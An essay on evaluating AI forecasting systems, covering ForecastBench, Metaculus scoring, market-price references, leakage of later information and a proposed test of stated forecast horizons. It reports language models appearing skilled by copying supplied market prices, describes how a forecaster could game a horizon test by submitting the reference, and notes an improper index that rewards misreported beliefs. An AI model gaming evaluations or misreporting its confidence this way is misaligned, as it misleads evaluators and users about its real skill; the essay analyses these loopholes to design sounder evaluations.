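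Where a market exists, a forecaster can beat a base rate by copying the price. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a tournament for AI forecasters that uses the market price as the reference. A forecaster that copies the price scores zero there, and with a fee it would score below zero. But the reference price has to be current. The prices that ForecastBench supplies are ten days old by the due date. On 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0843 for the supplied price and 0.0767 for the price on the due date. If the supplied price were the reference, a forecaster could gain 0.0076 per question by looking up the current one. It could also beat a fee of 0.01 by answering only where the price had moved by more than ten points. ForecastBench avoids this by scoring against the due-date price. Metaculus instead hides its crowd forecast for a time after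 many tournament questions open.

Prizes can encourage gambling too. Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each total score. A bot certain to score 10 points has a squared score of 100, but a bot with equal chances of scoring 0 and 20 has an average squared score of 200. According to Metaculus, the method is essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, and highly correlated questions get less weight. Long-range questions are few and often depend on the same events, so a tournament of them would have less protection against gambling.

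### The dispute over copied prices

A model can easily appear skilled on ForecastBench's market questions by relying on the market price it is given. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, then the best model on those questions, had submitted the exact price it was shown on 26 of 122. Its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. They wrote that staying close to the price works but reveals little about what a model can do.

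When the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had reached parity with superforecasters, Good Judgment complained that the announcement didn't mention copying. Good Judgment cited a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market. In its written reasoning for one meeting, the system "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

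Dominus then calculated the score of a forecaster who submitted every supplied price unchanged. In August 2026, this forecaster would have scored 70.93 on ForecastBench's index, where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and a constant forecast of 50% gets 50. That score matched or beat 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries. The organisers' own baseline models scored a median of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so the median model given the price would have scored higher by copying it.

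Two entries stood out, with Cassi AI's system beating the due-date price by 0.022 in Brier score and the superforecasters' median forecast beating it by 0.017. Each result is significant alone, but neither remains significant after correcting for the 527 entries tested. Dominus thinks it fair to skip the correction for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That reasoning is more convincing for the superforecasters, who earned their reputation elsewhere, than for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because of its high rank on the same benchmark.

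The human result also rests on only 57 resolved market questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that a tournament needs about 350 resolved forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02 over the market.

Vaticinus Research (2026), a firm that develops forecasting systems, instead measured how much better outcomes are predicted by combining a model's forecast with the market price than by using the price alone. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, it reports that frontier models improved the log score by an average of about 0.001 across 25 ForecastBench rounds, with no increase in two years. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09 in the 2024 round. An improvement of 0.09 is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60% to nearly 66%, while 0.001 would raise it to 60.06%.

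Vaticinus also points out that subtracting the market's Brier score from every forecaster's score doesn't change their ranking if they all answered the same questions, because the same amount is subtracted from each. The subtraction does matter when forecasters are allowed to abstain, because it determines how abstaining scores relative to answering.

A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, because a good independent forecaster will often agree with a good market. Still, the two analyses suggest that ordinary language models add very little to a price they can see. Specialised systems may add something. Vaticinus found slightly higher values for outside entries that do their own research, but called the signal fragile. To find a model's own horizon on such questions, evaluators would have to run it with and without the price. They would also have to block prediction-market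 sites during its searches, as Wang and colleagues did.

### A test of horizon statements

An evaluation could test a stated horizon directly, in four steps:

1. The evaluator announces a class of questions, a reference and a schedule of lead times.
2. The forecaster names the longest lead time at which it expects to beat the reference.
3. It files a probability for every question at every lead time, including those beyond its stated horizon. Users see only the forecasts within the horizon, and the evaluator keeps the rest.
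4. As outcomes arrive, the evaluator calculates the average gain over the reference at each lead time. The gain should be clearly above zero before the stated horizon and close to zero after it.

ForecastBench already collects forecasts at several lead times for each data-series question, so the organisers would need to add a stated horizon and a reference.

Evaluators need to define "close to zero", because real skill may not show up in a short record. They should set a margin, such as 0.01, and accept the stated horizon only if the whole confidence interval for skill beyond it lies below that margin.

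A forecaster could cheat by naming a short horizon and then submitting the reference for every later date, which would guarantee a gain of zero. To prevent this, the evaluator can pay for forecasts beyond the horizon too, but at a lower rate. Suppose a forecast within the horizon earns its gain G minus a fee of 0.01, and a forecast beyond it earns a tenth of its gain with no fee. Including a lead time within the horizon pays if

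G − 0.01 > G/10

which means G has to be above about 0.011. The table applies this to invented gains.

| Lead time | Expected gain | Payment within the horizon | Payment beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.0040 |
| 6 months | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.0025 |
| 12 months | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.0012 |
| 24 months | 0.006 | −0.004 | 0.0006 |
| 36 months | 0.002 | −0.008 | 0.0002 |

This forecaster scores best by stating a horizon of 12 months. It would lose 0.0128 in total by stating three years and 0.0133 by stating three months. Because every forecast earns at least part of its gain, honest probabilities remain the best choice both before and beyond the horizon.

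Some forecasters will have a negative gain beyond the horizon only because they are overconfident. The evaluator can check for this by rescaling their probabilities with a slope fitted to other questions. A forecaster whose rescaled forecasts beat the reference could extend its horizon by correcting its confidence.

The questions also need fixed resolution dates. Leaving out unresolved questions, as niplav had to, would favour a forecaster who always said 100%, because questions that resolve early usually resolve yes.

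The hardest requirement is enough independent outcomes. Detecting an edge of 0.01 over a market takes about four times as many forecasts as an edge of 0.02, or roughly 1,400 at each lead time. Ruling out a gain of that size beyond the horizon should take a similar number. If the gains on n questions from the same period have a correlation of ρ with each other, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

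independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred questions are worth about nine, and no number of questions from the same period is worth more than ten. Collecting the equivalent of even 350 independent forecasts would therefore take 35 separate periods, or 105 years at a lead time of three years. With a correlation of 0.01, it would take four periods, or twelve years. The test is practical now for lead times of weeks or months. For longer ones, evaluators would have to choose questions whose outcomes have little to do with each other.

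### Evidence that arrives sooner

Simulated worlds let evaluators score long-range forecasts without waiting for real events. Evaluators can start thousands of independent strategy games or epidemics and introduce a regime change in some of them. They can also restart a game from the same point many times and count how often an event happens. This gives the true probability for someone who knows the full state of the game, and evaluators can compare a forecast with that instead of with one noisy outcome. They could then tell whether a forecaster had reached its own limit or the limit for everyone, which a real track record can't show. Evaluators can't infer a horizon for inflation from a horizon of fifty turns in a game, but they could test whether a forecaster can recognise where its skill ends in a world it hasn't seen before.

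Evaluators can also get immediate results by setting questions in the past, with lead times up to the time since the model's training data ended. Wang and colleagues' system takes the forecast date as an input, so evaluators could ask about the same outcome from several dates. It has produced questions for two dates four months apart.

Information from after the forecast date can leak into a test. Wang and colleagues let models search an archive of pages captured before that date, which is safe, and the live web, where pages may contain later information. Another language model reviews each web page without seeing the question or the answer, and withholds the whole page if it contains later information or its date is unclear. A rival system's filter, which did see the answer, once removed a legitimate forecast because it had come true. The reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. A second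 review of 3,087 pages, with more reasoning, found later information in 14 that had passed the first.

That is a rate of only 0.5%, but if the sample was representative, about 1,400 such pages got through in a run of roughly 2,300 forecasts. Many of them probably had nothing to do with the question. The second review can also miss such pages, so the true rate may be higher. All eight models also improved when they searched only the archive, so leaks can't explain the whole benefit of searching.

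Leaks of later information are particularly harmful when evaluators are measuring a horizon, because they would tend to make skill appear to last longer than it does. A forecast dated three years before the outcome could draw on three years of leaked writing, while one dated a week before could draw on only a week's worth. Evaluators could check for leaks by including questions that nobody can predict, such as whether the last digit of a future trade figure will be even. Any skill on these questions would have to come from a leak.

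Unresolved questions can also give an early indication of accuracy. Karger and colleagues score forecasts on open market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast, which usually moves towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. For a question about 2036, though, this would mostly reward a forecaster for predicting next year's crowd forecast.

Quantile questions ask for several percentiles of a numerical outcome, so one inflation figure can test a forecaster's whole distribution, whereas a yes-or-no question tests a single threshold. That figure is still only one outcome, so quantile questions don't reduce the number of separate periods that a horizon test needs. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

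Metaculus already collects full distributions for numerical questions, but the log score depends only on the probability density at the actual outcome. If there were 300 measles cases, the two forecasters who both gave a 70% chance of exactly 300 would get the same log score, however far from 300 they put the remaining 30%. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) would be better for the forecaster who put it closer to 300.

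Log scores penalize false certainty more heavily than Brier scores do. In an example from Metaculus' FAQ, moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the log score if the forecaster is right and subtracts 2.3 if it is wrong. The Brier score would worsen by only 0.018 if the forecaster is wrong.

### What an evaluation should publish

A single ranking can't show where a forecaster's skill ends. Evaluators would need to publish at least the following:

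- Skill at each lead time, with a confidence interval and the number of separate periods behind it. The forecasts at different lead times should come from the same model on the same day. The end date of its training data belongs here too, because accuracy falls as that data ages. Metaculus' model leaderboard counts only forecasts from the first year after a model starts forecasting, for this reason.
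- Coverage at each lead time, together with the rule for missing forecasts.
- Scores that react to extreme errors. For numerical questions, these should include both CRPS and the log score. For yes-or-no questions, the log score should accompany the Brier score.
- The reference, the rule that produced it and the date on which the evaluator fixed it. The results should also show what a forecaster would have scored by copying the reference or any price it was shown.
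- The measured leak rate, if the questions are set in the past. Wen and Gui, in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, object that forecasting benchmarks often report an overall score without saying how leaks or uncertainty affect it.

Tournaments and evaluations should publish the underlying scores as well as any index made from them. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported a superforecaster score of 80.3 on market questions. By August the score was 75.6, although the forecasts dated from 2024 and hadn't changed. Dominus traced the fall to the index, which ForecastBench rescales as the pool of market questions gets harder.

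An index can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. For a single question, ForecastBench's index is 100 minus the distance in percentage points between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would maximize its expected index by forecasting 100%. After a reader pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute agreed that the index isn't a proper score and explained that ForecastBench's ranking isn't affected. But training a model on the index one question at a time would push its forecasts toward 0% or 100%, even when it was uncertain.
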